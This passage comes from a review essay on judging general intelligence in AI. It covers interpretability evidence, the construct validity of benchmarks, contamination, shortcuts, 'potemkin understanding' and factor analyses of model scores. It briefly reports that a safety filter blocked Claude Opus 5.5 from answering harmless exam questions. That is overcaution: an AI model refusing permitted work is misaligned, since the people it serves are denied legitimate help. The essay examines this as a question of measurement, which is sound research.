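The evidence from language models is thinner. GPT-3 could add up three pencils, two pens and four erasers, but gave the wrong total for three chickens, two ducks and four geese. GPT-4o could replace chosen numbers in a list but made mistakes when replacing chosen words in a sentence. Kumar and colleagues take these mistakes as a sign that the models used separate methods for what should be the same task. GPT-4 added the animals correctly, but they point out that it might just have more of these separate methods, covering more cases.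 If so, right answers do not count against the hypothesis, although wrong answers support it, and only examining the model's internals could refute it.

Lindsey and colleagues examined the internals of Anthropic's Claude in 2025 and found that it added 36 and 59 partly by estimating that a number around 40 plus a number around 50 is about 92. The answer is 95, so another part of the process must correct the estimate. Kumar and colleagues count this as a collection of rules of thumb rather than a proper method. But people estimate too, and combining a rough total with an exact last digit can be a reliable way to add. Longer sums would test how far the method extends.

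### Do tidy internals help?

In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) have begun to test whether a better-organised network learns better. They trained a helper network to compress the main network's activations, and trained the main network to make them easier to compress. When the main network drew a butterfly, this made its internals more symmetrical in some runs, but the butterfly's body came out slightly worse.

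The researchers also tried the method on division modulo 97, a form of clock arithmetic with 9,312 possible problems. They trained the network on half the problems and tested it on the rest. With the best version of the helper, the median run took 8,000 training steps to get 99% of the test problems right, compared with 98,000 without a helper. This supports the claim that regular internals help a network generalise. The cause is not entirely clear, though, because some helpers with fixed random weights, which had learnt nothing about the main network, also cut the number of steps by more than half. Part of the benefit may come from any limit that keeps the activations simple.

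These experiments also show that a network's internals can provide information that its score does not. In one ordinary run, the network mastered its practice problems in under 1,000 steps, but its score on new problems stayed near zero for tens of thousands more and reached 99% only after about 79,000. During that time, regular patterns formed in its activations, faintly at first. Someone who recognised them while the score was still near zero could have predicted that the network would generalise. But the patterns are easier to recognise in hindsight, and the researchers knew what the finished ones looked like.

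### Which organisation counts as intelligent?

Researchers can look inside two networks and find that one represents forces and the other represents ellipses, but this doesn't show which is more intelligent. To judge that, they need a standard, such as the five pillars that Subasioglu and Subasioglu propose. They may be able to check whether a system's internals meet the standard, but they can't learn from the internals whether general intelligence requires it.

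Kumar and colleagues prefer one organisation to another because it should make a system better at learning and creating new things, a prediction about behaviour that examiners can test. The two skull networks would give the same output for any input, but an examiner could train both to draw the skull with its mouth open and see which needed fewer steps. Kumar and colleagues compare such networks to two students who both do brilliantly in a mathematics olympiad, only one of whom becomes a great mathematician, but we would normally learn which one from what they did afterwards.

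This makes internals useful as evidence about general intelligence, but it is no reason to include them in the definition. Block's argument might still be a reason to do so, but the networks in these studies are not complete lookup tables. Researchers who call one network better organised also usually mean that it should do better at some task.

Testing a taxi network with detours is easier than interpreting its millions of weights. Internals would be more useful for large language models, whose possible tasks are so varied that people can test only a tiny fraction of them, but these models are also the hardest to interpret. Most of the findings come from networks trained on a single subject, and those on language models concern single behaviours such as adding two numbers. Even in the orbit study, Vafa and colleagues preferred to test how their network adapted to new tasks, partly because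 the internal mechanisms of large models are hard to understand.

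## Whether the tests measure what they are said to measure

Most claims about the abilities of large language models still depend on benchmarks, because the models are so hard to interpret from the inside. Benchmarks are often said to measure something broader than the tasks they contain. GSM8K, for example, consists of word problems in basic arithmetic, but *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) notes that its makers called it useful for probing "informal reasoning ability". A high score shows that a model can solve problems of this sort, but whether it also shows that the model can reason about other things depends on the benchmark's construct validity.

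Poor validity can mislead in either direction, because systems may pass a test without the ability or fail it despite having the ability.

### Coverage, prediction and agreement

Content validity is the extent to which a test covers what it is meant to measure. A driving test held entirely in a car park would leave out most of driving. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities that matter under the European Union's AI Act. Of the relevant coverage, 61.6% concerned a model's tendency to state falsehoods, and none concerned evading human oversight.

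A test has criterion validity if its scores predict an outcome outside the test. If learners who do well in a driving test later have fewer accidents, the test probably measures driving ability. For an AI system, the outcome might be how well it does a job once a company starts using it.

The remaining evidence is how scores relate to other measures. Scores on two reasoning tests should correlate with each other (convergent validity), and they should correlate less with scores on a test of something else (discriminant validity).

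Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, checked this by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what the makers said they measured, then compared how the models ranked on each one. The rankings from reasoning benchmarks agreed with one another, but they agreed about as well with the rankings from knowledge benchmarks. Part of the reason may be a general factor behind all the scores, which the analysis did not remove. Even so, a high score on one of these reasoning benchmarks is poor evidence of reasoning *as opposed to* knowledge. The difference matters because developers can supply knowledge through training data, but a system has to reason when that knowledge runs out.

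Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, a shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared subject did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

The BBQ benchmark is supposed to measure social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell from the passage. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ as their only bias result, so they may announce progress on bias when their models have mainly become better at reasoning.

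### A review of 445 benchmarks

Few benchmark makers collect this kind of evidence. Bean and colleagues started with 46,114 papers published up to 2024 at leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. They used a keyword search and a language model to narrow these to 522, from which 29 experts selected and reviewed 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models.

| What the makers did | Share of benchmarks |
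|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave some evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with others like it | 35.2% |
| Compared models with people | 32.4% |
| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

The definitions were contested in 47.8% of cases. Including those with no definition, about 59% of the benchmarks lacked an agreed account of what they measured. Around 39% relied at least partly on questions chosen because they were easy to get, which can distort the results in ways that are easy to overlook. For instance, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that people can handle by hand, so a model's score on its questions would not predict how well the model does with larger numbers.

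The percentages are approximate. Two reviewers read 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without presenting them at a conference. A benchmark can also be valid even if nobody has shown that it is. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, and worry mainly about people who treat it as a test of general logical reasoning.

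### Questions from the training data

Contamination can raise a score without any change in ability. Suppose a model can solve 60% of unfamiliar questions, but has memorised the answers to a quarter of the test from its training data. It will get all of the memorised quarter right and 60% of the rest, for a total score of 70%. We can't tell from the score alone whether a model is like this one or can solve 70% of unfamiliar questions.

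Researchers usually check for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. Bean and colleagues report that when researchers did this for GSM8K, performance dropped significantly, which probably means that contamination had inflated the original scores. They add that contamination can happen even when developers act in good faith. Developers keep whichever training methods raise the score on a popular benchmark, so their models gradually come to suit that benchmark in particular.

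Outsiders also have to trust developers not to train their models on the test problems. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which created the benchmark, had kept their partnership secret until then, and only a verbal agreement prevented OpenAI from training the model on the problems. The case shows how little outsiders may know about a model's preparation, though it does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement.

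Testers can rule out contamination by keeping their questions private or writing them after a model's release. Contamination also cannot explain how a model solves a problem that nobody had solved before.

### Passing without the ability

A system can also answer a new question correctly by a shortcut, a method that doesn't require the ability the question is supposed to test. Caban cites a review of ten benchmarks for AI agents, seven of which had flawed tasks. In one of the seven, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline booking tasks, presumably because the right outcome in those tasks was to leave the booking unchanged.

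An agent that scored 60% on this benchmark might therefore have shown real skill on only 22% of the tasks. Testers can find such a flaw with little effort by first running the test on a system that clearly lacks the ability.

Other shortcuts show up only when testers change a familiar question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 recent models a set of easy questions. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had either accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle and missed a changed detail. On the original puzzle, a model that followed the logic and one that recalled the textbook solution would give the same answer.

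### Exams written for people

Even an exam with new questions and no obvious shortcuts may be valid for people and invalid for machines. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why with the example of a haiku, a poem whose lines have five, seven and five syllables. Someone who thinks the middle line has eight syllables will define a haiku wrongly and write haiku whose middle line is too long. People misunderstand the concept in only a few such ways, so an examiner can be fairly sure that a person who defines a haiku correctly understands what one is.

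The argument can be put more exactly:

- An interpretation *f* of a concept sorts every possible example or definition into valid and invalid. The correct interpretation is *f\**.
- F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have, and F_l is the set that language models might have.
- A set of questions S is a *keystone* if anyone whose interpretation is in F_h and who answers all of S correctly must have the interpretation *f\**.
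- A keystone is a valid test for language models if F_l is the same as F_h.

If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model may answer every question on a test correctly and still get the concept wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the sham villages that Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they failed in 40% of cases to produce an example of it, and in 40% to edit one. When they had to say whether an example fitted the concept, they were wrong about 28% of the time. The paper reports this as a "potemkin rate" of 55%, on a scale where 100% is equivalent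 to guessing. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a line that broke it, and then correctly answered that the words did not rhyme.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to judge their own examples. GPT-4o contradicted itself about a third of the time, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, did so less than 2% of the time. On another test, models wrote questions, gave answers that were meant to be either right or slightly wrong, and then marked the answers. In about a third of cases, o3-mini's mark did not match what the answer was meant to be, so either the answer or the mark was mistaken.

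The weak point of the study is that Mancoridis and colleagues did not give people the same tasks as the models. They judged that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, but plenty of students can define a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone) and then fail to find one in an exam. The models tested are from 2025 or earlier, so the rates should not be applied to current ones.

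The argument about exams requires only that machines make different mistakes from people, so it does not depend on those rates. Kelly and colleagues found such differences in models from late 2026. Their human volunteers did worst on mathematical and verbal questions and best on questions about pictures, while the models did the opposite. Across 19 kinds of question, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64.

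Professional exams are weaker evidence about a machine than about a person, even if nobody has cheated. A good exam for machines would use questions that expose the mistakes machines make, and examiners would have to keep revising it as those mistakes changed.

### Easy questions, sixteen times over

Humanity's First Exam tries to test models on tasks that people find routine. Kelly and colleagues point out that models can help produce computer-checked proofs of famous conjectures and still fail at such tasks. One of their questions shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them.

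The exam has 544 questions in 136 families. Each family consists of one original question and three variants that change details such as names or layout but require the same reasoning. Each model answered every question six times. If *c* of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them picked at random are all correct is

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(*n*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four things from *n*. This is 1 if all six answers are correct, but only 5/15, or a third, if one is wrong. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a family gives the family's score, which is the chance of getting all sixteen answers right.

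The family score is very sensitive to small failures. Suppose a model always answers three of the four questions correctly and answers the fourth correctly five times out of six. Its accuracy on a single try is about 96%, but its family score is 33%.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of the questions right on a single try. Their family scores ranged from 80.5% to 92.4% and averaged 85.8%. Claude Opus 5.5 was less than seven percentage points behind the leader, GPT-6.2 Astra, on a single try, but 29 points behind on family scores.

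A model's family score can drop because it answers the same question correctly on one occasion and wrongly on another, or because it gets a particular question wrong every time. Across the 18 models, each problem accounted for about half of the shortfall. GPT-6.2 Astra mostly had the second problem, consistently getting a few questions wrong. If the 2.2% of answers it got wrong had been scattered at random, its family score would have been about 70%, not 92.4%.

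Kelly and colleagues conclude that the top models rarely lack the underlying ability, because in nearly every family they succeeded at least once in sixteen attempts. This is a generous standard, especially for counting, where a guess may be right.

It is also unclear how people would do, because nobody asked volunteers to answer sixteen times. On a single try at the original questions, volunteers were right 90.8% of the time, which is worse than the five best models did on the whole exam. If their mistakes were scattered at random, they would get all sixteen right only about 21% of the time, though real mistakes probably cluster. So the exam does not show that models are less reliable than people. It also does not show how often models fail at everyday tasks, because Kelly and colleagues deliberately chose questions that some earlier model had got wrong.

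The exam gives a reason to distrust a single high score as a measure of competence. Someone who relies on a model for a job with sixteen simple steps needs the model to get every step right.

### Failures that come from the test

Some failures reflect the conditions of a test rather than a missing ability. The psychologist Chaz Firestone warned in 2020 against confusing the two when comparing machines with people, and the philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf made a similar point about language models.

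Formatting is the simplest example. Desai and colleagues compared their rankings of three models on 14 benchmarks with those from an earlier project, HELM. On ten of the benchmarks the rankings agreed well, with an average correlation of 0.74. On the other four, which required free-text answers to match a label exactly, the correlation was only 0.25, probably because HELM had first shown the models some worked examples and Desai and colleagues had not. The comparison is rough because it covers only three models, but a model that writes "The answer is twelve" when the marking program expects "12" will be marked wrong even though its answer is correct.

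Other conditions also affect scores. Caban describes a customer service benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The agents' success rate changed by up to nine percentage points depending on which model played the customer, much as GPT-6 Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles depended on its harness. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes gave no answer, mostly because a safety filter blocked it. Counting those cases as correct would raise its family score from 63.0% to 67.4%. Kelly and colleagues count them as failures because the questions are harmless. This is fair when choosing a product, but a blocked answer doesn't show whether the model can count.

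We make allowances like these for people without thinking about it. When Kelly and colleagues asked four volunteers to list the capital letters in a sentence, three left out a letter or added one. Nobody would conclude that they could not recognise capital letters. The researchers put the mistakes down to human error, as they did for 244 of the 248 wrong answers volunteers gave during the exam's development. By the same standard, a model's slip should not automatically count as a missing ability.

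Someone determined to defend a model could blame the test for every failure. Anyone who blames the format should therefore predict that the model will succeed when the examiner changes the format but keeps the rest of the task equally hard.

### Predicting success on new tasks

Accurate predictions can also show that a benchmark measures the ability it is named after. Test makers can use its scores to predict how a system will do on tasks it has not yet tried, then check whether they were right.

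Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, point out that ordinary scores are little use for this. The model DeepSeek-R1 got 79.8% on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Someone who knows only that figure has to give the model the same chance of solving the easiest problem in the set as the hardest. The method that Zhou and colleagues propose, which *Nature* published in 2026, works like this:

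1. A language model rates each question on 18 scales, using written rubrics, from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. Eleven scales are for cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are for areas of knowledge. The other two record how unusual the question is and how much work it involves. For example, a story about where a girl will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for working with quantities.
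2. The researchers run an AI system on 16,108 rated questions from 63 tasks. From how its success varies with the demands on each scale, they estimate its ability on that scale. The 18 estimates make up its ability profile.
3. They compare the profile with the demands of a new question. With only four scales, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 should fail a question that demands 0, 4, 1 and 0, because its second ability is too low.
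4. For better predictions, they train a simple program on the ratings and past results to estimate the chance of success on each new question.

Zhou and colleagues tried this on 15 language models. Their program predicted success on individual questions better than rival programs that used the text of the questions without the ratings. Its advantage was especially clear on tasks and benchmarks absent from its training data, the most relevant case for general intelligence.

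The ratings also showed that many existing benchmarks required abilities they were not supposed to measure, or lacked questions at some levels of difficulty for the ability they were supposed to measure. The scale for how unusual a question is helps with contamination, because a model may do well on common questions only because it has seen similar ones.

If ratings of what each question demands can predict which questions a model gets right, that is better evidence of a test's validity than a plausible name. If the model had mostly memorised its right answers, they would have little to do with those demands, and the ratings would predict them poorly. But the rubrics describe difficulty in terms that make sense to people, and questions are sometimes hard for models for other reasons. In one family of four spatial questions in Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant,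 although the other three required the same reasoning and caused few mistakes. All four would probably have received almost identical ratings, so the ratings would not have predicted this difference.

A score can also predict results without measuring any single ability, as a postcode can predict income. So far the method has predicted only answers to benchmark questions, and predicting whether a system could run a project for three months would be a different and harder test.

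### Do valid results add up?

Reynolds (2026) argues in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that combining many narrower conclusions can fail to establish that broader conclusion, even if every narrower one is sound.

In one of Reynolds's invented examples, a model answers 90% of legal questions correctly when the examiner supplies the relevant texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99% of the fabricated citations in memos that a product drafts after searching a legal database. These results don't show that the reviewed memos are reliable, because the first study did not involve searching and the second counted only fabricated citations. If the search misses an important case 20% of the time, a fifth of the final memos could have a serious defect even though both results are correct.

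The conclusion can fail even when the two studies use the same systems and the same tasks, because reviewers' average catch rate may not hold for each system. Suppose a strong system and a weak one each draft 100 memos, and 10 of the strong system's drafts and 40 of the weak one's are defective. The weak system's mistakes are obvious, so reviewers catch all 40 defective memos. The strong system's are subtle, so they catch only five of the 10. Overall, they catch 45 of 50, or 90%. Applying that rate to each system would suggest that reviewers miss one defective memo from the strong system and four from the weak one, when they actually miss five and none.

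Reynolds applies the same reasoning to test batteries for AGI. Good results in law, mathematics, coding and spatial reasoning fit both the hypothesis that a system has general intelligence and the hypothesis that it is good at short, self-contained problems in a familiar format. Both hypotheses also predict success on short problems in medicine, so adding a battery of those would not help to decide between them. A long project with missing information would help, because only the first hypothesis predicts success there.

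This objection applies to counting subjects, not to inferring ability from performance. Reynolds accepts that evidence can build up if researchers test the links between one kind of task and the next. Zhou and colleagues tested one such link by using results from some benchmarks to predict results on others.

People with a specific use in mind can often avoid the problem. A law firm can ignore the benchmarks, give the system a few hundred of its own requests and count the defects in the memos. Someone who claims that a system has general intelligence can't test it this way, because the claim covers tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

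## Whether one general ability lies behind the scores

If a single ability lay behind success on all tasks, a few good tests could measure it, and the results would help predict how a system will do on other tasks, including ones nobody has thought of. Psychologists have argued for more than a century about whether people have such an ability, and researchers now apply the statistical methods from that debate to language models.

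### Spearman's finding

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is also likely to be better than average at arithmetic and remembering lists. *Defining intelligence* (Gignac and Szodorai, 2024) puts the average correlation between such tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means the scores are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly.

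Spearman summarised the pattern with a general factor, g, the single dimension that best captures how people differ across all the tests. It typically accounts for 35% to 50% of the variation in their scores. It is at the top of the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, on which Hendrycks and colleagues based their battery. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) cites findings that g predicts job performance and education, and that people's g scores from two different batteries correlate at more than 0.95.

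g describes a group of people rather than any one person. Hernández-Orallo (2019), in *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns*, stresses that the correlations between test scores depend on both the tests and the population. If everyone in a town had the same scores, however able they were, there would be no differences to summarise and so no g.

### What the percentage means

Studies of g often report the share of variation that belongs to the first principal component, the weighted total of the scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If there are K tests and every pair correlates at r, that share is

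[1 + (K − 1)r] / K.

If four tests all correlate with one another at 0.90, their first principal component accounts for (1 + 2.7) / 4, or about 92%, of the variation in scores. If the tests were unrelated, the share would still be 25%, because each test would contribute a quarter of the variation.

The share also depends on the number of tests. At a correlation of 0.5, close to the human average, it is 62.5% for four tests and 54% for twelve. Some researchers instead report a general factor that leaves out what is specific to each test, which usually gives a lower figure. So a higher percentage in one study than in another may be due more to the method than to differences between the minds tested.

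The formula also shows that the percentage is mostly the average correlation in another form. A share of 92% adds very little to the observation that the scores correlate at 0.90, and it can't explain why they do.

### Correlations without a common cause

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistical summary of test scores, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes those scores to correlate. Some psychologists accept psychometric g but deny that psychological g exists.

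Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that test scores would correlate if different tests drew on some of the same mental processes. Suppose the mind has 100 small processes that vary independently from person to person, and each test uses 50 of them chosen at random. Two tests will share about 25, so their scores will correlate at about 25/50, or 0.5. This is roughly the correlation psychologists find in people, although the example includes no general ability.

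Another alternative is mutualism, the theory that abilities start out separate but help one another develop. A child who reads well learns more words, which makes reading easier and leads the child to read more. Years later, the child's vocabulary and comprehension will be closely related, even though they began as separate abilities. Gignac and Szodorai describe related network models, in which intelligence consists of interconnected skills with no central ability.

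Test scores can still predict performance if one of these alternatives is true. In Thomson's example, someone who does well on ten tests probably has many of the 100 processes in good order, and will probably do well on an eleventh test that draws on the same 100. The prediction fails if the new test needs processes that none of the others used. If a single cause lay behind the scores, good performance should carry over to that test as well, so tests unlike the earlier ones would help to decide between the explanations.

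### The same pattern in language models

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) looked for a general factor in models instead of people. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-copies, leaving 591. They compared these models' scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialised knowledge.

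Every pair of tests correlated positively, and the average correlation was 0.73, well above the average for humans. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. There was also a weaker factor for knowledge and reading together, but not the four separate abilities the researchers had expected. These results are strong evidence against the assumption behind many leaderboards that each benchmark measures its own unrelated ability, an assumption that *AI Cartography* (2026) calls naive.

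But the battery was narrow. It had no tests of spatial ability, short-term memory or speed, and its three knowledge scores correlated at 0.98 or more, so they measured almost the same thing. Ilić and Gignac accept that this may have inflated the factor. They add that models don't get tired or bored, and that many of the tests had hundreds of questions, so the scores contained less random error than people's do. Even on the six shortest tests, the average correlation was still 0.63.

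Later studies found similar results. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor accounts for 75% of the variation across 156 models and 10 benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, kept the 421 of 548 model configurations on a leaderboard that had scores on enough benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular setting, such as high or low reasoning effort, so one model can appear several times. Only 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks, and among these the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variation. Both studies took their scores from the same company, Artificial Analysis, so they are not fully independent.

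### Better at everything, for whatever reason

Suppose a company has separate teams for mathematics, coding and law. Its models score 50 on all three tests in the first year, and each team raises its own score by ten points in each of the next two years. The scores correlate perfectly and one component explains 100% of the variation, although no team's work helped any other.

Krakauer points out that real models differ from a human population because each is built to improve on earlier ones, so old models tend to be bad at everything and new ones good at everything. Models also learn from overlapping collections of internet text, and developers work to raise their scores on well-known benchmarks. Any of these could make scores on different tasks rise together.

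Researchers can test how much of the pattern comes from the passage of time by predicting each score from the model's release date and analysing what is left over. A model then counts as good at coding only if it scores better than expected for its release date. When Krakauer did this for 19 models on five benchmarks, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all the correlations stayed positive.

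Zhu used a slightly different measure, the first factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common. That share fell from 74.5% to 59.6% after the same kind of adjustment. The drop of 14.9 percentage points is very uncertain, with a 95% interval running from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall. When Zhu counted each model only once, the drop was 24 points.

Model size may also explain the general factor. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the factor correlated at 0.54 with a model's number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that ordinary factor analysis of models mostly measures their size. When Kearns used a statistical model that estimates the effect of size separately from particular capabilities, the dominant factor disappeared. The resulting capability estimates predicted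 scores on unfamiliar benchmarks better than estimates from methods that mixed the two.

None of this shows that the general factor is an illusion. If newer and larger models have more general intelligence, removing the effects of date and size removes part of what the researchers want to measure, just as adjusting for age would hide much of how children's abilities grow together. Zhu similarly points out that the effect of date includes real progress. But the adjustments do show that a large part of the factor could be predicted from a model's release date or size, without giving it any tests.

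Researchers also disagree about how many factors lie behind the scores. Zhu describes earlier studies that found three factors in 29 models and eight in 60, and says the number depends on the rule for when to stop counting as well as on the data. Zhu's own rule gave one factor. Yet three factors predicted scores on a benchmark left out of the analysis slightly better than a simple average did. For four benchmarks of professional and agentic work, the average explained 77% of the variation and the three factors explained 81%. This advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, which fitted less well overall. A single number apparently captures most of the differences between models but not all of them.

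### Did the general factor rise and fall?

Krakauer argues that the general factor has weakened as developers have taken different approaches. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025 on 14 benchmarks, although more than half of the possible scores were missing. He then grouped the models into four periods and analysed four benchmarks, one of general knowledge, two of mathematics and one of coding.

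| Period | Models | Average correlation | Share from the formula | Reported share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 80% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 57% | 64% |

Krakauer says that in the second period every laboratory took the same approach, using larger models and more data, so all abilities rose together. In the last period, models appeared that reason at length before they answer. They did especially well at hard mathematics and science, which could explain why the correlations fell.

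The formula reproduces the first three shares almost exactly. When correlations are unequal, it gives only a minimum, which is why the last reported share is higher than the formula's value.

Four models are far too few to establish that the first component's share of the variation fell to 64%. With four models, three components always account for all the variation, so the first would account for at least a third even if the scores were random. Krakauer calls this result descriptive and says the data can't confirm a second factor. He relies more on the earlier fall from 92% to 77% when he added a fifth benchmark, but each of those figures comes from seven models. For a single pair of tests, a drop in correlation from 0.90 to 0.73 between groups of seven could easily be chance.

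The tests may also have become too easy. As models approach full marks, their scores bunch together, and the small differences between them are a poor measure of ability. Spearman encountered a similar problem when testing people. He found an average correlation between test scores of 0.78 in a group with low ability but only 0.47 in a group with normal ability, and concluded that general intelligence matters less among abler people. Hernández-Orallo describes a later experiment in which the abler group got harder problems. The effect disappeared, and the abler group's scores even correlated more strongly. He also looked for Spearman's effect in programs that play video games and in very simple artificial agents, but did not find it.

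Krakauer also reports that abilities trade off against one another once the general factor is removed. In the five-benchmark analysis, the ten remaining correlations averaged −0.24, and seven were negative. But when the general factor weights five tests about equally, as it did here, the remaining correlations must average about −1/4, even if getting better at mathematics never makes a model worse at coding. Similarly, if you compare a student's marks in five subjects with that student's own average, marks above the average have to be balanced by marks below it. The pairs that remained positively correlated are more informative. Competition mathematics correlated with graduate-level science, and school arithmetic correlated with coding.

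Even a well-established fall in the general factor would not mean that models were becoming less intelligent. The average score on five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods that Krakauer compares. If every model became excellent at everything, and the differences between models were small and unrelated, the general factor would disappear when general intelligence was most common.

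### Intelligence or achievement?

A general factor might also reflect what models have been taught. Gignac and Szodorai define intelligence as the greatest capacity to achieve new goals, and distinguish it from achievement, which comes from instruction and practice. Passing the bar exam, for example, counts as achievement because we expect law students to have studied for it.

Most adults can repeat a list of about seven digits after hearing it, and psychologists include this task in intelligence tests. Two college students practised it for about 250 hours and reached 68 and 82 digits, and one later reached 106. Practice of this kind barely helps with anything else, and in another study people who trained on digits did no better with letters. So a score that is some evidence of general ability in an unpractised person is very little evidence of it in someone who has spent months on the task.

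Developers often train models on material similar to the tests, and Gignac and Szodorai concluded in 2024 that there was more evidence of artificial achievement than of artificial intelligence. Ilić and Gignac left the question open, although Krakauer attributes the same conclusion to them. They gave their factor the neutral name "artificial general ability" because they could not tell whether it was achievement or intelligence.

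Correlations between scores can't by themselves show whether one general ability lies behind them. A student who works hard at every subject will have high marks in all of them, and so will a student who finds every subject easy. Models have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, but that evidence comes from new tasks, not from the general factor.

### Could we do without intelligence?

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop asking whether models are intelligent. They identify three assumptions behind tests of intelligence:

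- *generality*, that a system should do well on a wide range of tasks;
- *stability*, that some fixed set of tasks can stand for all the others;
- *realism*, that intelligence is a real property which explains how well a system does.

One view defines a model's generality as its average performance over the tasks it might face. If people start to use models for something new, testers can add that task without first deciding whether it requires intelligence.

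This is attractive because researchers have never agreed on what intelligence is, and a company choosing a model to summarise documents doesn't need them to. Dhar and colleagues also observe that people don't always prefer answers from the models that score best on the ARC-AGI puzzles. That is weaker evidence against one general ability than they suggest, because people may prefer an answer for its style, and because scores on most benchmarks correlate strongly.

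In one thought experiment, three engineers each build a robot to play handball, badminton and polo. One engineer trains the robot on all three sports, and it does well at all three. Another assumes that only handball and badminton matter, so the robot fails at polo. The third tries to give the robot a general "athletic intelligence", but the sports make such different demands that no single ability can serve them all.

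In this story, Dhar and colleagues more or less assume their conclusion. The question is whether one ability could serve all three sports, and they stipulate that it can't. They also say the successful robot learns a representation "that transfers flexibly across all tasks". A realist could reasonably reply that this is what "athletic intelligence" means.

Their mathematical argument has a similar limit. They prove that testing a model on n tasks instead of one shrinks the possible error in predicting its performance by a factor of about √n, so a hundred tasks would shrink it tenfold. But the theorem applies only to new tasks drawn from the same source as the tested ones. Results from a sample of office work can predict performance on other office work, but not on running a laboratory. To predict beyond the source, you need some reason to think that the new tasks depend on what made the model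 succeed at the old ones. Assuming that they do is a modest form of realism, because whatever made the model succeed must be something about the model, even if it isn't a single ability.

So Dhar and colleagues are right about people who already know which tasks they care about. But an underlying ability, however many parts it has, is useful to someone who wants to know how a system will handle unexpected situations.

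### General but not very good

An average can also hide an important difference between systems. Like Musser, Hernández-Orallo distinguishes a system's generality from its ability, but he also tries to measure both.

Generality is hard to measure. The variance of a system's scores across tasks is an unreliable measure because it also depends on the size of the scores. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of one agent that scores 3, 3, 2 and 3 and another that scores 6, 6, 4 and 6. The second agent's scores are double the first's, which makes their variance four times as large.

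His later work, which Dhar and colleagues adapt, uses the difficulty of the tasks instead. Let h be difficulty and ψ(h) the proportion of tasks at that difficulty which the system solves. Capability is the area under the curve of ψ. A fully general system solves everything up to some difficulty and nothing beyond it, and the *spread* measures how far a system departs from this pattern:

spread² = 2 × ∫ h ψ(h) dh − capability².

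Generality is 1 divided by the spread. Suppose difficulty runs from 0 to 10. The last column uses Dhar and colleagues' formula, which measures how widely the successes are scattered around their average difficulty.

| What the system solves | Capability | Spread | Spread in Dhar and colleagues' version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Everything up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | 3.2 |
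| Half the tasks at every difficulty | 5 | 5 | 6.5 |
| Only tasks harder than 5 | 5 | 7.1 | 3.2 |
| Everything | 10 | 0 | 9.1 |

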